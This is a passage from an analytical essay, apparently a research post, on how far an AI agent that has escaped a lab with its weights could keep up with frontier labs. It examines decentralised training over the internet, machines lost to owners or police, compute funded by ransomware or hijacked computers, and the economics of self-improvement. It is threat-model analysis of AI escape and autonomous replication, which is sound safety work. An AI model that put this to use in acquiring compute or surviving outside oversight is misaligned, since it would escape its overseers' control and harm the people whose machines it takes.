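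Working systems exist. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* describes Petals, software that lets volunteers each serve a few layers of a model and keeps running when devices disconnect abruptly. On the project page, BigScience's *Petals*, the developers report speeds of up to 6 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights and up to 4 for one with 180 billion. An agent could work at that pace on tasks that aren't urgent.

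Most outside agents would have no reason to run a model this way. An agent that can rent eight-GPU machines can fit a whole copy of a large open-weight model on one or two of them, and smaller open models fit on a single GPU. The copies then only need to exchange messages. As long as each copy fits in one place, a hundred copies in a hundred places can do nearly as much inference as a hundred in one building.

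### Why training needs so much traffic

Training makes many small corrections to a model's weights. The machine runs the model on a batch of text and calculates which way to shift each weight so that the model would have predicted the text better. The list of shifts is called the gradient, and it has one entry per weight. Applying one gradient is called a step, and a large training run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

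To speed up training, many machines can each hold a copy of the model and process a share of every batch. They must average their gradients before updating the weights. Otherwise, the copies would diverge, producing many poorly trained models instead of one well-trained model.

For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient at 16 bits per weight is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link of 1 gigabit a second, sending it once takes

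16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds

or about 4.4 hours, for a single step. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in roughly 235,000 steps, by Epoch AI's calculation. At 4.4 hours each, the exchanges alone would take about 120 years. (The usual method of averaging sends roughly twice this volume over each link, which doubles the time.) In a data centre, hundreds of chips each send a small part of the gradient at the same time, over links that carry tens of gigabytes a second, and they finish in under a second.

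There are two ways to cut the traffic, and they multiply. The machines can round each number they send from 16 bits to 4, and they can exchange every 500 steps instead of every step. One exchange then takes 4,000 seconds, which works out at

4,000 ÷ 500 = 8 seconds per step

The 8-second exchange matters less the longer the training step takes. Suppose a group of 200 H100s trains the trillion-weight model on 2 million tokens per step. At six operations per weight for each token, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed, the arithmetic takes about 150 seconds, so the exchange adds only about 5%. For a mixture of experts that uses a tenth of its weights for each token, the arithmetic takes 15 seconds, but the group still has to exchange all the weights, which adds more than 50%. The group can hide some of this delay by continuing to train while the data travels.

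The example uses 200 chips because of memory, which is harder to reduce. Besides the weights, training stores the gradient and several running averages that steady the corrections. With the usual methods, all of this takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights. That fills 200 H100s, or 25 eight-GPU machines, before counting the activations. Communicating less often between groups doesn't reduce the memory needed, because each group still has to hold a complete model and its training state, and the machines inside a group still need fast links. The 4,600 chips that $100 million a year would rent could form 23 such groups, but only if they came in blocks of 200 rather than eight.

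### From DiLoCo to 72 billion weights

The 500 steps come from *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on training one model across several poorly connected clusters. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model alone for 500 steps. The clusters then average the changes in their weights and use the average to update a shared copy. Each cluster starts the next round from the updated copy.

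The DiLoCo paper tested the method on models of 60 to 400 million weights and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With one worker training alone, the 150-million-weight model reached 16.23. Eight workers that exchanged gradients at every step reached 15.30, and eight DiLoCo workers reached 15.02 with 500 times less communication. Going from 8 DiLoCo workers to 64 took eight times as much compute but improved the score only from 15.02 to 14.96.

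Training wastes more compute as it is split across more copies of a model, which matters for anyone whose compute comes in many small pieces. Epoch AI used results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same pattern continues, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested this with anywhere near 10,000 copies.

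In 2024, Prime Intellect, which builds tools for decentralised training, used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Its clusters exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. Nous Research followed in 2025 with Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, using a different method to compress the gradients.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run so far. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then sent each other only the largest changes, rounded to 2 bits, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later updates, so small changes were delayed rather than lost. An exchange took about 70 seconds on links no faster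 than a good office connection, and the chips were busy about 94% of the time.

Covenant-72B was a decent model by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. That is slightly better than the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which came out in 2023 and was trained on almost twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and a checkpoint of Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) said people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

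The 72-billion-weight model was close to the largest that the participants could hold. At 16 bytes per weight, it needs about 1.15 terabytes of memory, and eight B200s have roughly 1.5. The team had to keep moving part of the training state out of the GPUs to make room. *FoMoE* (2026) notes that most earlier low-bandwidth methods also depend on full copies of the model, and tries to avoid this by spreading a mixture of experts over the participants.

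Training can also run through a pipeline, as inference does, so that no participant has to hold the whole model. This sends more data between machines than inference does, because the activations for an entire batch are much larger than for one token and gradients have to travel back along the same route. But Epoch AI points out that doubling a model's width doubles the traffic and quadruples the arithmetic, so the links matter less for bigger models.

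*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training an 8.6-billion-weight model, Pluralis-8B, in this way over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs with ordinary internet connections. The team divided the model into seven stages and compressed the activations about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage averaged only a small, randomly chosen fraction of their weights at a time, in the background. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have.

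Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger model but a much shorter run. His company, Macrocosmos, split a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages on 48 separate A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. The chips trained the model at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The company stopped after two days to save money, having trained the model on only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used for Covenant-72B. The run therefore shows that a pipeline of this size can operate over the internet, but not that it can produce a good model.

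The table compares these runs with Grok 4, xAI's frontier model of July 2025, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. For Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B, the compute is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

| Run | Year | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
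| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 1/16,000 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/760,000 |

The comparison with Grok 4 understates how far the 2026 runs are behind the frontier, because frontier training runs have grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that the compute they use grows about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 uses about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

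### How far training over the internet could go

Epoch AI reviewed over a hundred papers on decentralised training and concluded that slow links probably won't prevent training at frontier scale over the internet, which partly contradicts the second premise. The existing methods save bandwidth in different ways, and most projects have used only one or two of them, so they have a lot of room to improve. However, Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips. The biggest active network it found, which was training Covenant-72B, had about a 300th of the computing power of a frontier data centre.

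But the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If they and the frontier both kept up their pace, they would meet after about five and a half years. To estimate how long this growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other computing networks. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, was the largest volunteer computing project ever. At its peak, it could have done a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own hardware worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that today's networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times larger but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

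Folding@home and Bitcoin mining don't fit an outside agent very well as comparisons, because Folding@home's users volunteered and Bitcoin miners buy their machines openly because mining pays them. An agent can copy the public training methods, but not the volunteers' goodwill or the miners' legal business. The 20-fold growth started from almost nothing and came mostly from having more and larger contributors.

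The methods allow a rough estimate of how much effective compute the agent would lose by training on scattered hardware. For the 23 groups of 200 H100s, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 for each eightfold increase in copies gives a penalty of about 1.8, and a little idle time raises it to about 2. The compute ratio in the $100 million example would then rise from 370 to about 700 for pretraining, which is training a model from scratch. If the agent had only single GPUs and had to train through a pipeline at 65% of normal speed, the ratio would be above 1,000.

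The twofold or threefold slowdown from imperfect links is substantial, but much smaller than the difference in the number of chips. Even with perfect links, 4,600 H100s would need about two years to train a trillion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens, and a twofold slowdown would make that four. With the same slowdown, a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token would take about five months, if its slower exchanges added no further delay and every chip was used for training rather than to earn money for rent. That run would use a fortieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

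Large companies also spread training over several sites, but under very different conditions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Companies do this to find enough electricity, and they can lay fibre-optic cable between the sites. Moving data can still limit them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, even inside data centres, it begins to limit training above 2 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about four times the likely size of the largest runs at the end of 2026, so it could slow the labs before long, while an outside agent's runs would be far too small to reach that limit.

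### When machines vanish

Nearly all these results come from runs whose participants wanted them to succeed. Some participants left halfway through, but they left one at a time and for their own reasons, and newcomers were waiting to replace them. An outside agent would lose machines because their owners discovered it was using them or police seized them, and it might lose many at once.

Avraham and colleagues explain that ordinary training software fixes the list of participating machines at the start. If one disappears during an exchange, the others wait until a time limit runs out, and then the whole job ends. Labs' training runs are also interrupted, but less often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It could recover each time by bringing in a spare machine and restarting from a saved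 copy. If machines disappear every few minutes, a run that recovers this way spends most of its time restarting.

Training methods that exchange updates infrequently tolerate disruption much better. Douillard and colleagues tested what happens when each worker's update has a 50% chance of getting lost, and perplexity became only 2.1% worse. They also varied the number of workers during training and found that the total compute mattered, but not when it was available. In the lost-update test, though, workers kept their own progress and shared it later, whereas if a machine is seized, all its progress since the last exchange is lost.

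Pluralis-8B is the best evidence so far on how training copes when machines really do leave. Over the 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, about 15 departures a day, and training continued throughout. In smaller tests, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed an exchange, and it recovered once the team dropped the failing machines. However, the company ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines and kept four of its own in each middle stage, so the model would have survived even if every volunteer had left at once. An outside agent has no such reliable core unless it can find machines that nobody will take away.

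Cruz lists machines that their owners can reclaim at short notice as future work for Orion. Newer methods are getting better at handling uneven connections, a milder problem than losing a machine for good. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) lets workers exchange data with randomly chosen peers, so none has to wait for the slowest. Its method clearly beat DiLoCo when some links were slower than others. In *SPICE* (2026), each worker sends less data to more peers, and training keeps most of its speed when links slow down temporarily.

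The more machines a group needs, the more often it is interrupted by losing one. Suppose owners and police find 5% of an agent's machines each month, as in one of the earlier examples. A single machine then lasts 20 months on average, which is no obstacle to training. But a group that holds a trillion-weight model needs 25 machines and stops when it loses any one of them, which happens about every 24 days. Regularly saving copies makes that manageable. Hijacked home computers would drop out far too often for this to work. If each is on for ten hours at a time, a group of 25 loses one every 24 minutes, and 25 home computers couldn't hold a model of that size anyway.

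Replacing a group also takes time, because the new one has to download the current weights before it can help. That 2-terabyte download takes 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about three days at 60 megabits a second.

Volunteer projects let strangers join, so they need protection against cheats and saboteurs. Lidin and colleagues had a validator score every participant's updates, and Avraham and colleagues checked each machine before admitting it. An outside agent could do without most of this if all the machines ran copies of it and the copies cooperated. It would still need a way to coordinate them. Covenant-72B, for example, passed its updates through a commercial storage service, and such a service could close the agent's account.

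### Training that tolerates slow links

Pretraining is the worst case for scattered hardware, because every machine changes all the weights and all the machines have to synchronize those changes. Other kinds of training need much less synchronization.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Labs use it to teach models to reason and to work as agents. Most of the chips' time goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. A machine that does this needs only the weights, not the rest of the training state, so a trillion-weight model at 4 bits fits on one eight-GPU machine instead of 25. It sends back text, and a 10,000-token attempt is about 40 kilobytes, or one fifty-millionth the size of a full gradient for the same model.

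The weights change during training, so these machines need occasional updates, but the updates can be late. Epoch AI notes that the machines often use a version of the model that is two to five steps old. They can therefore keep working while a new version downloads. If a machine goes offline, the run loses only some unfinished attempts.

Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that scattered machines can help train a model over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, it used more than 800 of them to generate attempts at tasks. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them, partly because the company discarded sets of attempts the model couldn't learn from. So about four-fifths of the compute could be almost anywhere. The machines that did the training still had to hold the full training state and apply the updates.

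An outside agent might therefore need only one well-connected cluster and could scatter the rest of its hardware. For a trillion-weight model, the cluster would need at least 200 H100s or the equivalent, which rent for about $4.4 million a year at $2.50 an hour each. Losing this cluster would also hurt the agent more than losing any other part of its hardware. Prime Intellect went back to a single site for its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3, which suggests that a company with a free choice still prefers to keep its chips together.

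The demands of fine-tuning fall between those of running a model and pretraining one. Fine-tuning every weight takes as much memory as pretraining and the same exchanges between machines, but for far fewer steps. A common shortcut is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. If a trillion-weight model gets 10 billion additional weights, their gradient is 20 gigabytes at 16 bits, which takes under three minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second without compression. Their training state takes 160 gigabytes, compared with 16 terabytes for training all the original weights, though the frozen weights still have to fit in memory somewhere. Petals supports this kind of fine-tuning, with other people's machines holding the frozen layers.

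Generating synthetic data, text that one model produces for training another, consists entirely of inference. Prime Intellect has also done this on scattered machines, in a project called SYNTHETIC-2.

All these methods start from an existing pretrained model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and released. An outside agent would also have a released model to start from, and the slow links would do little to stop it from training that model further.

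## How a compute shortfall becomes a growing lag

The compute gap is easier to interpret as a time lag than as a ratio, because a lab with 370 times an outside agent's compute doesn't have models that are 370 times better. If a lab's resources grow ninefold every year, they grow 81-fold in two years and 729-fold in three. A rival with a 370th of the lab's resources therefore has what the lab had between two and three years ago.

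### Turning a ratio into years

Labs get more chips every year, but they also learn to get the same result from less arithmetic, for example by improving the training data or the design of the network. Effective compute, *E*, combines the two:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is physical compute and *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much each operation achieves compared with some earlier date. If a lab triples its chips and also learns to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, its effective compute rises ninefold.

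The gap, *R*, is the lab's effective compute divided by the outside agents'. If both use equally good software, *R* is just the compute ratio. Natural logarithms (ln) make it easier to follow how the gap changes, because they turn multiplication into addition:

growth of ln *R* = (lab's growth in ln *C* − outside growth in ln *C*) + (lab's growth in ln *A* − outside growth in ln *A*)

Dividing the gap by the lab's speed gives the lag:

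lag = ln *R* ÷ yearly growth of the lab's ln *E*

The formula works only if a model's ability depends on the effective compute behind it and the lab grows at a steady rate. Neither is exactly true, so the results are rough.

Take the group of outside agents that spends $100 million a year on GPUs and faces a compute ratio of 370. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lab's compute and software efficiency each triple every year. The lag is then

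ln 370 ÷ ln 9 = 5.91 ÷ 2.20 ≈ 2.7 years

If the agents trained a model from scratch, it would be about as good as the lab's best model of 2.7 years ago. What happens after that depends on how quickly the agents' own resources grow:

| Outside agents' progress each year | Change in lag per year | Lag after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute triples, software triples | none | 2.7 years |
| Compute stays flat, software triples | +0.5 years | 4.2 years |
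| Compute halves, software triples | +0.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Neither improves | +1 year | 5.7 years |

If their compute stays flat, the agents fall half a year further behind every year, even if they learn everything the lab learns, because half of the lab's growth comes from chips they can't get. To catch up, they would have to grow their compute faster than the lab does. If it quadrupled every year while the lab's tripled, the lag would shrink by about seven weeks a year and take around 20 years to close.

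The starting ratio has only a modest effect on the lag. If outside agents took over the whole ransomware trade and brought the ratio down to 37, the lag would be 1.6 years. If the ratio were 1,500, as it would be between OpenAI's likely compute at the end of 2026 and the $100 million group's, the lag would be 3.3 years. Training on scattered hardware, which raises the ratio from 370 to about 700, adds less than four months. So a tenfold error in the estimate of how many chips agents could steal changes the estimated lag by only about a year. An error in the growth rates matters more over time because its effect accumulates.

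### Weights the agent could not have trained

An agent that has just left a lab with the newest weights starts with no lag. The lab has already trained the model, and the agent keeps the weights without needing the chips that produced them.

It couldn't produce such weights itself, however. With flat compute, it would have to make up the whole factor of 370 through better software, and at a threefold gain each year that takes

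ln 370 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 5.4 years

By then, the frontier would have advanced by 5.4 years. Until then, any model the agent trained from scratch would be worse than the one it escaped with, so at first it could only modify the weights it already had.

The 5.4-year figure assumes that the lab and the agents put the same share of their compute into the final training run, and labs put in a surprisingly small share. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published some figures on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Citing that post, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many of them with far fewer.

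Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they could do 10²⁶ operations in two and a half days. The outside group's 4,600 H100s would need about 21 months for the same work, or three and a half years if slow links halved their speed. Both times are well under 5.4 years.

But this shortcut works only for a group that already has Anthropic's methods and data. Much of a lab's remaining compute goes to experiments that test which methods work. The ratio of 370 is therefore a better guide to how slowly outside agents would discover new methods than to how slowly they could apply known ones. An agent that had spent months helping with a lab's research might know many of the lab's methods when it left, but it would not know those found afterwards.

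The agent could also keep training its existing weights. In a year, 4,600 H100s can do about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the agent's software triples in efficiency over that year, and the extra training helps as much as it would have in the original run. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, this would roughly double the effective compute, which equals about four months of the lab's progress in the illustrative case. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, the gain would be about one month. The agent would still end the year eight to eleven months behind, and it would have had no chips left to earn the rent. To do better, it would need ways of improving itself that get much more out of each chip.

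### How fast software improves

The threefold software gain is illustrative, but it is close to the published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold for open models, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices.

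The compute figure was too low for the fastest-growing labs, such as OpenAI, whose compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Using fourfold growth with any of the three software estimates doesn't change the results much. The lag at a ratio of 370 is between 2.1 and 2.4 years, and if outside compute stays flat, the lag grows by 0.50 to 0.57 years each year.

INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, provides a rough check on the formula. It is a fair stand-in for what a small group with scattered chips could build from scratch. INTELLECT-1 scored 100 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Meta's LLaMA-65B, released 21 months earlier, scored 110, so INTELLECT-1 was at least that far behind the frontier. Scaling Grok 4's compute back at fivefold a year suggests that the largest training runs of late 2024 used about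 2,800 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. With compute growing fivefold a year and software improving threefold, the formula gives a lag of 2.9 years. This is consistent with the benchmark scores, but so is any other lag of at least 21 months.

Software may now be improving faster than threefold a year. xAI used at least five times as much compute for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Yet Grok 4 scores 147 on the index, and every 2026 Claude model on Epoch AI's list scores at least 152. If the two companies were equally efficient in 2025, software efficiency rose more than fivefold in about a year. They may not have been, so some of the difference may reflect the companies rather than progress over the year.

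### Signs that the labs are speeding up

METR, the non-profit that defined ARA, spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The estimate is very uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

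The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. Its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reported that METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

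In the model, progress at twice the illustrative pace means that the lab's effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. If physical compute still only triples, software has to account for the remaining factor of 27. Nobody has measured a 27-fold gain in efficiency. The factor covers everything other than the quantity of chips, including better data and better reinforcement learning, and it depends heavily on the inputs. It would be about 6 at the bottom of METR's range and more than 200 at the top, so benchmark scores don't translate into effective compute with any precision.

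If an outside group with flat compute could copy every improvement in the lab's software, it would fall behind by only a quarter of a year each year, because chips would now account for a smaller part of the lab's growth. If its own software kept improving at the old threefold pace, it would fall behind by three-quarters of a year each year, and each of those years would contain twice as much progress as before. The gap would then widen by about 22 index points a year instead of 7. Whether outside agents can keep up with the labs' software therefore matters more than in 2024, when chips accounted for more of the progress.

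Anthropic has tried to make that harder. It kept most of the evidence METR found most useful out of the published report. KSL quoted co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He was probably thinking of rival companies, but a road map would be just as useful to an agent that left the lab last year.

The redactions also make METR's conclusion hard to check, and there are reasons to think the real acceleration is smaller. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and METR noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

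Anthropic's progress may also have come partly in a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, replots METR's data and finds that it fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump would add to outside agents' lag once, whereas faster progress adds to it every year. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that a jump alone could arguably explain the public models, but not the unreleased ones as well. Several of Anthropic's unreleased models had finished training between July and October, so comparing an outside agent only with models on sale would make its lag look shorter than it is.

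According to the same post, the speed-up exceeded the prediction of Ryan Greenblatt, one of the commenters in the 2024 exchange, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Lower scores are better. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

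Treating that factor of seven as a permanent growth rate in the model would be a mistake. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. A burst like that would end when the backlog ran out. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

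There are also doubts about the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noted a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026. He also mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubted this.

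A lag in years depends heavily on the pace of progress, as a comparison from the same data shows. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, using the same tokenizer. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. The difference between those scores is 2.7 years of progress at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but only four and a half months at the pace since February 2026. The second figure looks right for Microsoft, which compared its model with the one underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI four or five months earlier, in July. An outside agent whose lag looks short in 2026 may therefore still be far behind in ability.

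### The logarithm objection

Each further reduction in a model's prediction error usually takes several times more compute than the last, so ability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. One could argue that even a 370-fold difference in compute therefore makes only a modest difference to what a model can do, so an outside agent could remain a serious competitor.

But the formula already includes the logarithm. The labs face the same diminishing returns, and in the illustrative case they make one year of progress by multiplying their effective compute by nine. A ratio of 370 therefore corresponds to 2.7 years of progress, however one measures ability. The objection holds only if 2.7 years of progress is a modest difference.

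Recent history suggests that a lag of 2.7 years is large. Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index in June 2026 with a score of 162. The leader 2.7 years earlier was GPT-4, with 126. GPT-4 agents completed only the easiest of METR's first tests, while agents in the summer of 2026 broke into real companies.

Models can differ greatly in ability even when their losses are close. If OpenAI's scores use natural logarithms, GPT-4's 0.91 means that it gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, taking the geometric mean over the test data. The model that produced the mathematics gave it about 47%. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as scores approach the unknown limit on how well any model can predict text.

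The objection has more force when the gap is specifically in pretraining, because prediction error is a poor guide to how good a finished model is. Kaplan makes this point in arguing against using loss alone to limit AI development, since reinforcement learning improves a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 gives his figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the index:

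| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining but scored below both o1 and o3. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained 22 points with almost no improvement in pretraining. That is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also rose from 130 to 140 with nearly identical loss.

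Reinforcement learning tolerates slow network links, so an outside agent is at less of a disadvantage than the compute ratio suggests. But reinforcement learning still takes many chips, and the labs can do more of it too.

How much a lag matters also depends on the work. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, had risen at a constant rate. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI does much worse on messy real work than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's models improved at such work between June and October far more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

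If Naam is right, two or three years of benchmark progress may make less difference to the jobs an outside agent has to do, such as finding customers, keeping accounts and recovering from the loss of a machine. The agent would fall behind more slowly in these skills than in mathematics or programming, but it would also have started out worse at them than its benchmark scores suggested.

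## Self-improvement with little compute

The estimates of lag so far assume that an outside agent gets about as much progress out of each chip as a lab does. Ngo allowed in 2024 that an agent might keep up despite its shortage of compute if it were extremely good at improving itself. How good it would have to be depends partly on whether clever thinking can make up for a lack of experiments.

### Thinking and experiments

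Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a production process with two inputs. Researchers come up with ideas, and computers run the experiments that show which ideas work. Together they produce an amount of research effort, *F*:

*F* = (γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here *K* is the compute that goes into experiments, and *L* is research labour, whether it comes from people or from AI models. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments count compared with labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ) takes its place.)

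Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and a lab gets much more labour but no more compute for experiments. The effect on its research effort depends almost entirely on σ:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | no change | no change |

The effect of adding researchers without adding experiments depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. If σ is well above 1, a thousand times as many researchers can plan so carefully that the lack of extra test runs matters little. Experiments become the bottleneck when σ is below 1. At 0.5, even unlimited researchers can no more than double research effort, because they end up waiting for results.

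Research effort then improves software efficiency, *A*, at a rate of

θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where θ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. At λ = ½, doubling the rate takes four times the effort.

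Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They reasoned that when compute gets cheaper, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will spend a larger share of its budget on compute, while a company that can't will spend a larger share on researchers.

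Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years, and the labs spent a growing share of their money on it. This gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, so labour and compute seem easy to substitute for each other.

The second version of the model assumes that labs need experiments close to the size of their largest AI models. Those AI models were growing quickly, so the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. The labs still spent a growing share on compute, as a company does when it can't replace an input that is getting more expensive. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

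The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one counts operations or frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried several variations, and the contradiction remained in all of them. Their data are also weak, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of frontier experiments a lab can run never changes, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive.

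### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

The value of σ matters less for an outside agent than for a lab. A lab hires researchers and buys compute separately, but an outside agent's researchers are copies of a model, and every copy needs chips to run. If the agent has a 370th of the lab's chips, it has a 370th of the labour and a 370th of the experiments, so *F* in the formula is 370 times smaller whatever the value of σ. The agent can move chips from experiments to running more copies, but the lab can do the same, and it also has human researchers.

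The exponent λ makes a bigger difference. If λ is 0.5, so that progress scales with the square root of parallel effort, a lab with 370 times the research effort progresses only about 19 times as fast, because much of the extra work duplicates other work.

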